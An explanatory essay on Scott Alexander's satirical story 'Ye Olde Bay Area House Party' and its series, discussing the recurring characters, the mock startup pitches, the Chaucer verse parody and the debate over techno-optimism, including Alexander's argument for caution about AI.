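# Scott Alexander's "Ye Olde Bay Area House Party"

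## The author, the series and the people it mocks

"Ye Olde Bay Area House Party" is a short satirical story that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in the first half of 2024. It is the sixth in a series, which had ten stories by August 2026, about parties around San Francisco where guests describe absurd companies to one another and argue about technology. Despite the title and a few opening lines of mock-Chaucer verse, the party takes place in the present day, like all the others.

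### Alexander and his readers

Alexander is a psychiatrist who lives in the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. His first well-known blog was Slate Star Codex, and Astral Codex Ten is its successor. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast carries audio versions of posts from both. He mostly writes essays and book reviews, on subjects from ketamine to housing prices. Comedy is a sideline, and he seems a little rueful about its popularity. Scene Wiki's *Bay Area*, a machine-made index of passages from the blog, includes part of an essay on the cartoonist behind *Dilbert*. In it, Alexander says the two of them share a first name, baldness, an attempt at a normal job, and some funny writing on the side that people liked more than expected.

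He knows the people he makes fun of, partly from his work and partly from his social life. In another passage, he recalls that when he was in medical school, the joke was that everyone with ADHD went into emergency medicine. In the Bay Area, the joke is that they all found startups, and he says his own experience confirms it. As far back as Slate Star Codex, he told readers to look out for him at the Bay Area Winter Solstice, a secular midwinter gathering.

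Many of his readers belong to the same world. About 125 of them came to one meetup in Berkeley. His open threads, regular posts where readers talk about whatever they like, have carried job notices for MATS, a fellowship in AI safety, and for Constellation, an office building that houses much of the local AI safety scene, presumably because people in AI safety read the blog. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives another example, from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. One document in the case is a message in which Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, rebuts an article by Alexander and argues that the company should become less open as it gets closer to building AI, to which Musk replied "Yup".

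The guests come from several overlapping groups. Rationalists are a community that formed around the website LessWrong. They care about clear reasoning and were early to worry about advanced AI. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways to do the most good, and many of its members pledge 10% of their income to charity. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They often belong to one or both of the other groups, and they disagree about whether someone worried about advanced AI should work at a company that is making AI more powerful.

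On the other side are the techno-optimists, who think technology is the main source of human progress and want to speed it up. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a more extreme online movement that wants AI and all other technology developed as fast as possible, and it formed partly in opposition to effective altruism. Alexander mocks it in one line of *Bride Of Bay Area House Party*, where the narrator avoids e/acc parties because of rumours about consent violations, the joke being that accelerationists "don't know when to stop".

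These groups appear regularly in the stories. According to *Another Bay Area House Party*, every such party must contain an AI Circle, an Effective Altruism Nexus and an Urbanist Coven. The members of the Coven wear black hoods and sit in a pentagram plotting to ban windows, because they think people would stop opposing new buildings if they had no view to lose. The Coven caricatures the YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who campaign for more housing.

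Readers differ on how closely the party resembles real ones. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who knew the tech scenes of Boston and New York, found it unfamiliar. At the parties he knew, people played board games and discussed video compression, and anyone with a half-formed idea got polite advice instead of applause. Another reader suggested that the quiet parties belong to people who stayed at Google, while Alexander's belong to Berkeley rationalists who made enough money there to quit and do something strange. He admitted that nobody invited him to the rationalists' parties. People who do get invited have tended to recognise the description. In *contra ngo et al every every bay area house party bay area*, a post on LessWrong, the host of a real party themed on the stories reports that the borrowed house needed little decorating because it already looked like a parody of itself.

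### How a story works

The narrator, called "you", works at Google, can't flirt, forgets names, and doesn't want to be at the parties. *Another Bay Area House Party* opens with Pascal's remark that human evil comes from being unable to sit alone in a room, then blames the Devil, who uses the fear of missing out. In *Even More Bay Area House Party*, the narrator wants to find one partner and a few close friends, declare their social life solved, and never go out again.

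Once inside, you ask a guest what they are working on, and they give a short pitch for a company they have founded or want money for. You raise the obvious objection. The guest has already thought of it, but their answer makes the idea worse. You escape into another conversation, where the same thing happens.

The pattern appears from the first page of *Every Bay Area House Party*. Bob has left Google to start a company that sells war insurance. The narrator asks whether this isn't "massively correlated risk". The objection is sound, because ordinary insurance works because misfortunes are mostly independent. If a thousand households pay premiums and three have fires, the premiums cover the losses. A war hits every policyholder at once, so the insurer owes them all and goes bankrupt.

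Bob answers this objection by selling war insurance to businesses that suffer in a war, such as tourist attractions, and an equal amount of peace insurance to military contractors, who suffer when there isn't one. Suppose he sells $100 million of cover to each side and collects $55 million in premiums from each. Whether or not there is a war, he pays exactly one side and keeps $10 million. His answer is sound, and bookmakers balance their books in much the same way.

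Then you ask how business is going. Bob says it's going great and that Ayatollah Khamenei, the supreme leader of Iran at the time, has just bought a ten-billion-dollar policy. You ask whether it was the war version or the peace version, but Bob can't tell you because of a confidentiality agreement.

The balanced book protected Bob against not knowing whether a war would come, but not against a customer who can decide whether one comes. If Khamenei bought the war version, Bob has promised him ten billion dollars for an event Khamenei could cause. If he bought the peace version, a startup is now paying Iran to avoid war. Bob notices neither possibility and sees only a large sale. The joke depends on Bob being clever enough to solve the problem the narrator raised, because solving it has kept him from seeing the more important one.

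Other pitches turn an objection into a selling point. In *Even More*, Bob and his partner Ramchandra are selling "antistocks". Whoever holds a Tesla antistock must pay them the value of Tesla's dividend every year. (Tesla had never paid a dividend when the story came out.) Nobody would buy an antistock, so the company pays people to take it, and a holder profits if the stock falls and somebody else will take over the obligation for less. The narrator asks what happens if the holders don't pay. They answer that any loan has this counterparty risk, and that they only deal with accredited investors, who can't get rid of the obligation by giving a homeless man a dollar to take it. When the narrator says it sounds like a terrible idea, they are delighted and offer to make the narrator an anti-investor in their own company, because if it is going to fail, its antistock will never be worth more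 than it is today. The narrator refuses, and they ask if that means the narrator thinks the company will succeed.

Some of the material is real. In a note at the end of *Another*, Alexander thanks a friend for pitching him one of its companies, Skyhook, which promises to rescue people from bad dates within ten minutes using a passing aeroplane and a long rope. He also thanks another friend for telling him about a California bill that restricts the use of rap lyrics as evidence in court. Bob and Ramchandra build a business on that bill.

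The narrator is sometimes taken in too. By the end of *Another*, the narrator is convinced that the man with the rope is the future billionaire. In *Bride Of*, the narrator offers to invest in a restaurant whose menu describes a fried egg as it might sound to the Emperor Nero, but the investor Peter Thiel has already taken the whole round. This may be why readers disagree about how hostile the stories are. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that clever people now spend their lives inventing pitches to fool investors when they could be doing something useful. Another thought the party sounded wonderful. A third held that out of a hundred such guests, one will become a billionaire and another will set the cultural agenda for a decade, and that the fun is in guessing which. The stories are compatible with this third view, because the narrator is bad at telling which of the ridiculous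 pitches will get funded.

### The ten stories and their regulars

Every title ends in "Bay Area House Party". In order, they begin:

1. *Every* (2022)
2. *Another* (autumn 2022)
3. *Even More* (January 2023)
4. *Bride Of* (later in 2023)
5. *Son Of Bride Of* (2023 or early 2024)
6. *Ye Olde* (between January and early June 2024)
7. *Press Any Key For* (summer 2025)
8. *Sources Say* (by 5 October 2025)
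9. *SOTA On* (by 30 January 2026)
10. *The Foothills Of* (summer 2026)

Several of these dates are inferences. The evidence places *Ye Olde* only within a window of a few months, because Scene Wiki lists the story after "Links For January 2024" and before Open Thread 333. The numbered threads are weekly, and number 422 went up on 23 February 2026, so counting back 89 weeks puts number 333 on 10 June 2024. That date fits the thread itself, in which Alexander greets people he had just seen at Manifest, a forecasting conference held that weekend. The January date for *Even More* comes from *Bride Of*, in which Ramchandra mentions having told you about antistocks "back in January". The dates for the eighth and ninth stories, *Sources Say Bay Area House Party* (2025) and *SOTA On Bay Area House Party* (2026), come from the audio versions on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, and Alexander's own posts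 can only be earlier.

The early titles sound like monster film sequels, while the later ones tend to indicate a theme. *Press Any Key For Bay Area House Party* puts you in a wheelchair that works like a text adventure game, and *Sources Say Bay Area House Party* is full of journalists. In *SOTA On* (short for "state of the art", meaning a record score on an AI test), AI systems host the parties as a benchmark. The story after *Ye Olde* came more than a year later, by far the longest gap among those whose length is clear.

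Characters come back, usually with a new company because the last one failed, and they have stock excuses for the failure. One is that there was "no alpha left" in restaurants. Alpha is the finance term for returns above the market's, but this crowd uses it for any opportunity that others haven't used up. Another is that the company was a "zero-interest-rate phenomenon", something investors would fund only while borrowing cost almost nothing. In *Another*, a man whose name is statistically likely to be Michael or David has a startup that generates new myths for corporate clients. When the narrator tells him that more myths won't give life more meaning, he cites the example of Jesus, who he says didn't give up when the Minotaur kidnapped his daughter. He returns in *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, now named David, and is designing a cruise based on the *Odyssey*. His myths failed because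 people were attached to the old ones.

Vinaya has lasted longer than most of the characters. She first appears in *Even More*, where she organises innovation conferences as a left-wing plot to keep billionaires so busy accepting flattering invitations that they have no time to acquire more power. Nishin, the protagonist's old friend, changes his beliefs between parties. In *Foothills* he has joined what he thinks is a Buddhist sect but is actually a venture capital firm getting free help with picking startups.

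Bob and Ramchandra are the closest thing the series has to stars, and their businesses follow the financial news. In *Another*, they have moved from war insurance to a consultancy, set up after cryptocurrency prices crashed. Regulators read everything that bankers write to each other, so the pair will teach bankers to discuss their business in rap, which the California bill makes hard to use as evidence. By *Even More*, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX has collapsed, and Ramchandra explains that this has ruined the financial fraud industry, so they have turned to antistocks. In *Bride Of*, Ramchandra appears without Bob. Substack, the company that hosts Alexander's blog, has bought the antistock business and is about to launch the antisubscription, which lets readers pay to cancel out one subscription to a writer they hate. If 10,000 people subscribe and 4,000 antisubscribe, the writer gets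 paid for 6,000.

Bob and Ramchandra had gone missing from the series by *Ye Olde*, and a commenter asked what they were up to. *Press Any Key* didn't mention them. They reappeared in *Sources Say*, more than a year after the question. The male guests have pooled their money to have Ramchandra impersonate the right-wing blogger Curtis Yarvin, because a party with Yarvin at it attracts female journalists. Bob is building a marketplace that connects hitmen, customers and witches. Hiring a killer is illegal but paying a witch for a curse is not, so the witch takes the order and passes it on to a hitman. Both men are absent again from *Foothills*.

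## The Chaucer opening and the company pitches

Alexander opens *Ye Olde* with a verse parody of the eighteen-line sentence about spring that begins Geoffrey Chaucer's *The Canterbury Tales*, from near the end of the fourteenth century. In Chaucer's lines, April's sweet showers have pierced "the droghte of March" to the root, a west wind has breathed on the young crops, the birds are singing, and people long to go on pilgrimages. In Alexander's, Californian sun ends a rainy winter, and people set out for parties. Most English-speaking readers can spot a parody of the passage because teachers still make students learn it by heart.

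Alexander describes California's weather accurately. Will Irwin's *The City That Was*, a lament for old San Francisco, describes heavy rains that begin in November and grow lighter by the end of January, and summers when nobody has to worry about rain. Alexander had to reverse the weather in Chaucer's English spring, which arrives with the rain, because spring in California arrives when the rain stops. The reversal keeps Chaucer's idea that a change in the weather makes people restless.

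A reader on Astral Codex Ten asked whether "wild" has two syllables in one line of the verse, "Then, having filled his head with wild schemes". It probably does, because the metre requires ten syllables and the line otherwise has nine. Chaucer wrote the word as "wilde" and could pronounce the final e as a second syllable, as he does in "soote", his word for sweet. It's hard to tell whether Alexander had this in mind or just miscounted.

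Only the opening verse is medieval. The guests are people of 2024, and they talk about the war in Gaza, Elon Musk's tunnels, the origin of Covid, and whether there are too many superhero films.

Still, the likeness to Chaucer goes a little beyond the weather. His General Prologue introduces nearly thirty pilgrims, most of them known only by what they do: the Knight, the Miller, the Merchant, the Physician. Alexander's narrator, who can't remember names, also identifies people this way. In a passage on Scene Wiki, he worries that he has offended somebody he thinks of as "Dam Guy". Chaucer's Merchant would fit in at these parties, since he talks constantly about his profits and nobody knows that he is in debt.

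Both narrators are also too eager to get along with the people they meet, so the reader has to do the judging. When Chaucer's Monk explains why he sees no point in staying in his monastery, the narrator tells him his opinion is good. In *Ye Olde*, the narrator feels he ought to say something to one woman but keeps quiet, partly because "maybe next time you see her she'll be a billionaire".

But most of this was true of the series before Alexander added Chaucer. Guests had been introducing themselves by their companies since the first story, in 2022, so the verse draws attention to an existing resemblance. That resemblance is limited, because Chaucer's pilgrims are on a journey and range from a knight to a ploughman, while Alexander's guests are at a party and have either founded a company or are about to.

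### Landulgence and the ten per cent

Of Chaucer's pilgrims, the Pardoner would probably do best in the Bay Area. He carries a bag of pardons "comen from Rome al hoot" and a glass of pigs' bones that he passes off as relics. He sells indulgences, which the medieval Church granted as relief from the punishment still due for a sin, though many buyers treated them as a way to pay off the sin itself. *Ye Olde* has a startup called Landulgence, which combines the indulgence with the land acknowledgment, a statement at the start of an event that the audience is sitting on land that once belonged to a particular Native people.

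Land acknowledgments have critics on more than one side. The blog post *Land Acknowledgments Are Ridiculous Collectivist Nonsense* lists the Oscars, the Australian parliament and the 2024 Democratic convention among the places where speakers have made them. It denies that the land is still indigenous land, and complains that the speakers learned the tribe's name from Google five minutes earlier. The History News Network essay *Are Native Land Acknowledgments Empty Gestures?* objects that nobody gives anything back. It borrows a joke from David Mamet's film *State and Main*, in which an associate producer credit is "what you give your secretary instead of a raise", to argue that people offer acknowledgments when they don't intend to give land.

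Alexander had already written about the second complaint in *Bride Of Bay Area House Party*, whose hostess is about to raise money for the Automated Land Acknowledger, a talking device like an Amazon Echo. She thinks acknowledging the land once and then getting on with the meeting is tokenism, so her device can do it as often as every thirty seconds. It uses GPS to identify whose land it is on, because she can't remember the name of the people a few miles north ("Iwok or Ewok or something"). The narrator suggests that keeping track was part of the point, as a show of respect. She answers that more acknowledgments mean more respect, and compares the device to a Tibetan prayer wheel driven by a watermill, which earns good karma with every turn.

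Early backers get two devices so that each person can run both at once and be twice as respectful. The prototype soon announces that this is the unceded land of the Ohlone people and recommends celebrating their history with a bottle of sugar-free cranberry juice. The hostess tells the narrator that the Gold version has no adverts.

She mistakenly treats respect as an amount of speech, which a machine can produce with almost no effort. Landulgence offers rent, so it at least responds to people who call acknowledgments empty. This makes it the better joke of the two, I think because it is harder to say what is wrong with it. If the land was stolen, paying something for it seems better than just mentioning it. But if a small payment settles the matter, the founder can keep the land for very little money.

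One reader thought that Florida State University had "essentially done this for years". Its sports teams are called the Seminoles. The reader says the university has given the Seminole Tribe of Florida honorary degrees, scholarships and a museum, and bans anything that offends the tribe. The reader wasn't sure whether any money had changed hands. The Florida tribe has supported the use of the name. The Seminoles of Oklahoma, a much larger group by the reader's account, generally haven't, though they have done little to stop it. A real Landulgence would have the same problem, since its customers would be buying forgiveness from whichever claimant was willing to sell.

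Another reader tried to work out whether the rent Landulgence offered was fair, but made an arithmetic error. The reader took the rent to be $0.10 per square foot per year and calculated $435.60 an acre, close to the 2023 average of $486 for irrigated cropland in California. An acre is 43,560 square feet, so the correct figure is $4,356, about nine times the average farm rent.

The corrected figure changes who could afford to pay. A farmer paying nine times the going rent would soon be out of business. A household on a 5,000-square-foot lot in Berkeley would owe $500 a year, or about $1.37 for the night of the party. The cost is trivial for people who occupy small pieces of very expensive land, who are also the people most likely to hear a land acknowledgment.

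A third reader had met the attitude in real life at a bed and breakfast north of San Francisco, where some guests on a cycling holiday wanted to force every shop to sell only organic food. One acknowledged it would cost a lot more and said "that's a sacrifice I'm willing to make".

The story has a tithe as well as an indulgence. Someone has pledged to "give us" 10% of his "paltry academic income". The effective altruists' pledge goes to charities, and the usual argument for it is that even a modest salary in a rich country can do a great deal of good in a poor one. In the story, the people receiving the money seem to be the ones calling the income "paltry". A tenth of a $70,000 salary is $7,000, which would do a lot for a charity that hands out mosquito nets but wouldn't cover a startup's expenses for long.

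Alexander is making fun of something he promotes. Under a later story in the series, an Astral Codex Ten reader reported taking the full 10% pledge on 27 December, as member number 10,778, and saying so under Alexander's post "The Pledge". The reader then asked for a lifetime subscription to the blog that still hadn't arrived.

### Selling inattention

One guest's company sells not paying attention to things. Its new spinoff, Stop Paying Attention To The Marvel Cinematic Universe, is named after the long series of connected superhero films, which is also famous for spinoffs. The company has just signed its first big contract, under which Freddie deBoer will write 600 articles over three years.

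DeBoer is an essayist with a large Substack following. Years earlier, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander had used "the Freddie deBoer perspective" as a name for a kind of socialism especially interested in criticising other people on the left. DeBoer also writes about popular culture and regularly complains about the dominance of superhero films. The contract works out at 200 articles a year, or nearly four a week, and very few Marvel fans can give Marvel that much attention. One reader wrote "Fair play" about the dig at deBoer.

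The business plan is less silly than it looks, because writing about how tired you are of something reliably attracts readers. Ramchandra explains the theory in *Bride Of*, when he pitches the antisubscription. People may like some pundits, he says, but they probably hate more of them, and the hate is stronger. The Marvel spinoff applies the same idea to films. Its customers want to be rid of the subject, but the company can charge them only as long as they keep thinking about it.

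The T-shirt that readers liked best reads "WUHAN INSTITUTE OF VIROLOGY - SCIENCE THAT REPLICATES". The slogan puns on "replicates", which can mean that a virus copies itself or that other researchers repeat an experiment and get the same result. Many published results have failed to replicate, and rationalists like to complain about it. The Wuhan laboratory studied coronaviruses in the city where Covid first appeared, and some people believe the virus escaped from the lab.

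Alexander had written about that argument at length. In April 2024 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) carried his follow-up to a post about a debate on Covid's origins. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, had argued for a lab leak, and Peter Miller had argued that the virus came from animals. Alexander sided with Miller, and Wilf had written a reply. The shirt is therefore a joke about a theory that Alexander thought was probably false.

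Alexander had used a similar shirt in *Even More Bay Area House Party*, where a guest wears one from the "FTX Risk Management Department" shortly after the exchange's collapse. That shirt advertises something FTX plainly didn't have. The Wuhan shirt is cleverer because its slogan is true if the laboratory did leak the virus.

One reader wanted to buy it at once, and another wrote "Too soon!" A third, who works somewhere that depends on public money, was grateful for the laugh. The government there had tried to reduce waste by paying a private company to repeat two checks the staff were already doing.

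### Sloths, Hamas and the Thames

The tunnelling company has more history than the other pitches. It began in an earlier story, almost certainly *Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party*, as a plan to beat Musk's Boring Company, which digs tunnels to relieve traffic. The original pitch is on *The Boring Company*, another Scene Wiki page. The founder complains that Musk has dug only two miles in five years because his machines are too slow. He then read about paleoburrows, long tunnels in Brazil that farmers would discover by falling into them. A paleontologist identified them as the work of giant ground sloths, and some are half a mile long. He supposes that one sloth could dig half a mile in a year, in which case three sloths could dig three miles in two years.

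This would be 1.5 miles a year against Musk's 0.4. The multiplication is correct, but the founder made up the most important number during the pitch, which is that one sloth dug half a mile in a year. A long burrow could be the work of many animals over generations. The paleoburrows are real, although Boing Boing's *Paleoborrows* leaves open whether sloths or giant armadillos made them. A commenter there had already predicted that in 2022 Musk would announce "genetically engineered super armadillos to replace his boring machines".

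Ground sloths died out around the end of the last ice age, but by the time of *Ye Olde* the founder appears to have acquired some. When the narrator asks how they are, the founder sighs and says, "Lazy."

He worries that his new idea is "kind of offensive", so he checks that nobody else can hear. He has read that Hamas, the Palestinian group whose attack on Israel in October 2023 began the war in Gaza, dug 350 miles of tunnels there. The Boring Company has dug about three. He wants to hire Hamas's diggers, because he thinks the smart ones must be looking for new jobs, and rename his firm The Buraj Company to make it "more culturally appropriate".

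The obvious technical objection is that the tunnels are different sizes. The Boring Company's tunnel in Las Vegas is about 14 feet across, with a cross-section of roughly 154 square feet. If a typical Gaza tunnel is six feet high and three feet wide, its cross-section is 18 square feet, and 350 miles of it has the same volume as about 41 miles of Las Vegas tunnel. That is still more than 13 times what Musk has dug, so the founder's pitch, like Bob's for war insurance, could withstand the technical objection.

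He sees an armed group in the middle of a war only as a pool of underpriced engineers, and his idea of sensitivity is to change the company's name. When the narrator asks what will happen to the sloths, he says they're still working on it. He then wonders whether sloths are halal, meaning lawful for Muslims to eat, because he is thinking of feeding the old employees to the new ones.

He is also harder on Musk than Alexander is. In a post collecting readers' comments about Musk, Alexander asked whether the Boring Company was "a real failure", given that investors valued it at $6 billion and it was working on a tunnel under Las Vegas.

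Several readers replied with pitches of their own. One proposed that the geneticist George Church clone mammoths and glyptodonts (extinct relatives of the armadillo) to join the sloths in a theme park, and advised against putting a disgruntled man in charge of the electric fences. Another suggested that if people objected to Hamas, the company could hire yeshiva students, a reference to the secret tunnel at a synagogue in New York.

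*Ye Olde* also refers to the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road east of London with a tunnel under the river that nobody had started digging. Its planning application is notorious. Construction Briefing's *UK road project's planning application runs to 359,000 pages* describes the application as the result of 15 years of work on a £10 billion project. One reader of the story had never heard of the application and thought it belonged in Dante's *Inferno*. Another had worked on the crossing in about 2012 and had probably written a couple of the documents.

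Reading 359,000 pages at two minutes a page, forty hours a week, would take one person nearly six years. The crossing should take about six years to build, according to the encyclopedia article *Lower Thames Crossing*.

The famous number may be too high, however. Transport Action Network, a campaign group, listed the developer's application document by document and counted 554 documents and 63,330 pages, which would still take a year to read. This count leaves out whatever other parties submitted during the six-month public examination, which might explain some of the gap. For the application itself, an itemised list is better evidence than a round total in a headline.

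*A twist on the Thames*, a post by a former roads official, counts this story among the favourites of YIMBYs, who want Britain to build more, alongside the "bat tunnel" and the "fish disco". It puts the spending on planning applications at a quarter of a billion pounds before any digging. That is about £700 a page by the larger page count and nearly £4,000 by the smaller. The government still hadn't decided whether to approve the crossing when *Ye Olde* came out. It gave approval in March 2025, and early construction began a year later.

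The road's opponents think people are wrong to laugh at the page count. Thames Crossing Action Group's *TCAG letter to Britain Remade* (2024) answers a campaign for faster building, which had complained that the paperwork kept civil servants from designing projects that could help the economy grow. The group replies that the highways agency and its contractors prepare the application. It suggests that the critics read some of the documents, which it says contain evidence that the road would be "hugely destructive" and wouldn't fix the congestion at the existing crossing. If the group is right, people need some of those pages to find out that the tunnel is a bad idea.

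## The quarrel over whether technology is good

In *Ye Olde Bay Area House Party*, the narrator doubts one technology, apparently a dam, and is told "You're one of those people who thinks technology makes the world worse!" But a person can oppose one technology without opposing technology in general. According to a passage on Scene Wiki, the narrator is pretty sure he has "irreparably offended Dam Guy", and people are starting to stare. He imagines getting a reputation as someone who hates progress and never being invited to another party. So he turns to social advice he had vowed a few minutes earlier never to take, which is to imagine what a much cooler person would do and then do it.

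The threat shouldn't work on him, since he has spent the series wishing he could stay at home. But in the passage he thinks only about how he looks and never asks himself whether he was wrong about the dam.

One Astral Codex Ten reader called the discussion "way too real". Alexander had already teased this crowd in *Bride Of*, another story on the blog. Its narrator settles on a party for Progress Studies, a movement that looks for the causes of human progress, because although the last one was dull, "you hear they're getting better".

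### From the average to the dam

The argument against the narrator has three steps:

1. Technology has made people's lives much better on the whole.
2. This is a technology.
3. So this will make people's lives better, and anyone who doubts it is against progress.

A writer for Roots of Progress defends technology's record, rightly pointing to the end of smallpox and the growth of trade. The writer thinks these were well worth losing the chance to make a good living as a blacksmith.

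The third step doesn't follow, because an average is weak evidence about a single case. Suppose there have been 100 technologies. Ninety each made the world better by 10 points, and ten each made it worse by 20. The total is a gain of 700 points, which is an excellent record. But someone who opposed only the bad ten, and stopped them all, would have raised the gain to 900 and done more for progress than anyone who supported all hundred.

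The record is still useful if all you know about an invention is that it's new. By these figures, it has a nine in ten chance of doing good. For a proposed dam, where it will stand and who lives below it are better evidence than the overall record. Dams in general have done a great deal of good, but the Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975 and killed tens of thousands of people.

The reader who found the scene too real also objected that technology development is "a selection process", in which most technologies turn out well because people pick the ones that look good and try to use them in good ways. If so, doubters deserve some credit for technology's good record, and that record isn't a reason to stop scrutinizing new technologies, just as a publisher whose books are nearly all good shouldn't stop reading manuscripts before printing them.

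### Andreessen's manifesto and the dial

A guest who reasons this badly might seem like a straw man. In 2023 the journalist Matthew Yglesias kept starting an article about the same error and abandoning it because he couldn't believe anyone really made it. That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and Yglesias finished the article, *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, for his newsletter Slow Boring. New Savanna's *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023) quoted it on 23 October.

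Yglesias defines the fallacy as inferring that every individual advance is good from the true observation that technology has been an enormous benefit overall. His main counterexample is fentanyl. Drug makers and dealers have become much more productive at making and distributing it, and he is confident that techno-optimists who complain about open drug use in San Francisco would admit that this was bad. He also thinks it was good that people learned to dry herbs and make matches, but that the invention of the cigarette was not so good.

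Andreessen had written that more technology can solve any material problem, including those it creates. His examples included vaccines for pandemics, electric light for darkness and the internet for isolation. Yglesias replied that the other technologies Andreessen listed routinely save lives, while he himself had wasted an hour on the internet the night before watching somebody make meatball subs.

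A critic on the Genetic Literacy Project's site thought the manifesto was closer to a catechism, because so many of its sentences begin "We believe". Andreessen includes accelerationism among these beliefs, which puts him near e/acc, the movement for building AI as fast as possible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, had a different explanation for this kind of thinking. A commenter on Slow Boring summarises it by saying that people who argue this way treat progress as a single dial that everyone is trying to turn either up or down. The commenter says they usually know the world is more complicated, but think the public will be better off if they ignore the complications and call for more progress.

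I find this more convincing than the idea that they have made a simple logical mistake, and it fits the party better. If technology can only be turned up or down as a whole, someone who doubts a dam is also arguing for less vaccination and electric light, so it makes sense to get angry. But someone who has always demanded more technology will find it hard to make an exception for a dangerous one.

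Yglesias (2026) continues his case in *Technological progress isn't always good*. He accepts that the Luddites, who smashed machines to protect their trades, were wrong, but denies that people who resist new technology are always wrong.

### What a careful optimist can say

A commenter under Yglesias's Slow Boring essay offers a better version of techno-optimism. Without claiming that all progress is good, the commenter argues that activists and officials are bad at deciding which kinds to allow, so nobody should trust them to do it.

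Nuclear power is the best evidence for this view, and Yglesias accepts most of it. In the 1970s, campaigners got governments to regulate nuclear plants so heavily that they were no longer worth building. Some of the campaign leaders objected to more than the risk of accidents. The biologist Paul Ehrlich compared giving society cheap, abundant energy to giving "an idiot child a machine gun". Yglesias thinks that without these campaigns, other countries could have cleaned up their electricity as France did and produced much less pollution.

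Some people, such as Ehrlich, do think technology makes the world worse. More recently, according to The Spectator, the circle around the English writer Paul Kingsnorth has objected to all or most technology, and some at its fringes object even to the alphabet.

Reasonable doubts can also add up. Suppose a project needs approval from ten authorities, and each says yes nine times in ten. If their decisions are independent, the project has only a 35% chance of getting through, even though no single authority has been unreasonable.

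Harms are often easier to foresee than benefits, too. Anyone with a map can see which villages a dam will flood, but nobody can name the businesses that will use its electricity. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) tells how Henry David Thoreau scoffed at the plan for a telegraph from Maine to Texas because people in the two states might have nothing important to tell each other. Thoreau was wrong, but the essay warns against using such stories to avoid arguing about whether a new idea is good.

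Another reply is that people can opt out. The Roots of Progress writer suggests that anyone who dislikes an advanced economy could join a community like the Amish, or live as a hermit in the woods. Someone could avoid smartphones this way, but not a dam that floods the valley where they live.

The best of these arguments are about who should be able to stop a project and how much proof they should need. They give a government good reason to require fewer approvals, but they don't justify silencing the narrator, who was only talking at a party and has no power to stop a dam.

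### Nets for malaria and nets for fish

The story also mentions people fishing with malaria nets. Charities hand out bed nets treated with insecticide, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and some people use them to catch fish. A reader on Astral Codex Ten wondered whether Alexander got this from an essay that the writer Erik Hoel had published on 25 January 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Why is it so hard to know if you're helping?*

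The date fits, but Alexander could have found it elsewhere. Nine years earlier, GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015) had answered a *New York Times* article warning that the nets trap more fish than traditional fishing nets and that their insecticide kills fish. GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, recommends a charity that distributes bed nets.

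Hoel was writing about a new round of the same argument, which Andreessen had helped start. Andreessen, who wrote the manifesto, had used a 2021 study to call bed nets a "triple threat". He was condemning an inexpensive invention that saves children's lives because of a side effect. By the party's logic, this makes him one of the people who think technology makes the world worse, so the joke about the nets is sharper if Alexander had this episode in mind.

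The evidence on fishing with mosquito nets is poor. *Mosquito Net Fishing*, a blog post, discusses a survey in which 94 people said they had seen it and 36 said they hadn't. The survey can't show how common the practice is, because people who had seen it may have been more likely to answer. A proper study would compare waterside communities that had recently received nets with similar ones that hadn't. Rethink Priorities' *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries*, based on 16 hours of research, found too little evidence to settle either the harms or the benefits. One possible benefit is that women take up fishing and become more independent.

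Hoel calls the fishing question a red herring. His more serious doubt is about how long the nets keep saving lives. GiveWell's estimate relies on a review of five randomised trials that measured child deaths, and a single Kenyan trial from 2003 accounts for most of the result. The benefit faded in several of the trials. In a trial of treated curtains in Burkina Faso, child mortality was 26% lower than in untreated villages in the first year but about the same in the second.

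The Kenyan researchers also saw some fading, which they blamed on late re-treatment with insecticide after the 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Nairobi held up their imports. Hoel points out that the villages re-treated late weren't chosen at random, so something else about them might explain the difference. He also notes that malaria deaths in Africa stopped falling around 2015 even though the number of nets kept growing.

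Hoel had looked harder for faults in the nets than most of their critics had, but he still gave money to GiveWell's bed net programme. He thought the nets probably still saved lives, but that there was some chance the money would be wasted.

### The technology they wanted slowed

AI was the main reason people were having this argument in 2023 and 2024, though it doesn't come up in any of the lines that readers quote from the quarrel. Yglesias says Andreessen wrote his manifesto to head off worries about AI by stirring up a general feeling in favour of progress. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's critic, the manifesto says that opponents of unrestricted AI have blood on their hands, because AI will save lives and some people will die if it is delayed.

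Many of the people who wanted AI slowed down were hard to classify as for or against technology. Rationalists and effective altruists tend to like nuclear power, new medicines and building more houses, but they thought AI was different because it might become more capable than people and escape human control. Yglesias compares this to hearing that aliens with advanced technology will land tomorrow. You might be excited, but you would also remember that ocean-going ships brought disaster to the people already living in the Americas.

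Others worked out positions between the two camps. The economist Noah Smith is a techno-optimist, but in his Noahpinion post *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he separates what people will be able to invent from whether it will do them good. He is sure that powerful military drones are possible but much less sure that they will improve human welfare. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised an essay by Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for a view that doesn't reduce to "slow down" or "go faster". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asked how people could keep the benefits of science while making superhuman AI and other powerful technologies safe enough.

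Alexander holds a view of this kind, which he set out in March 2023 in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, an essay named after a formula for how much of their money gamblers should stake. He argues that technology is a great bet and that people have been too timid about things like nuclear power. But he also argues that you should never stake everything, even on a great bet, and that building something that could destroy the world means staking everything.

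Suppose a coin comes up heads three times in four, and each toss either doubles your stake or loses it. If you bet everything ten times running, your average result is about 58 times what you started with, but you have a 94% chance of ending up with nothing, because a single tail ruins you. Under Kelly's formula, you would bet half your money each time. A good record doesn't protect a gambler who stakes everything, since the next toss can lose all the past winnings.

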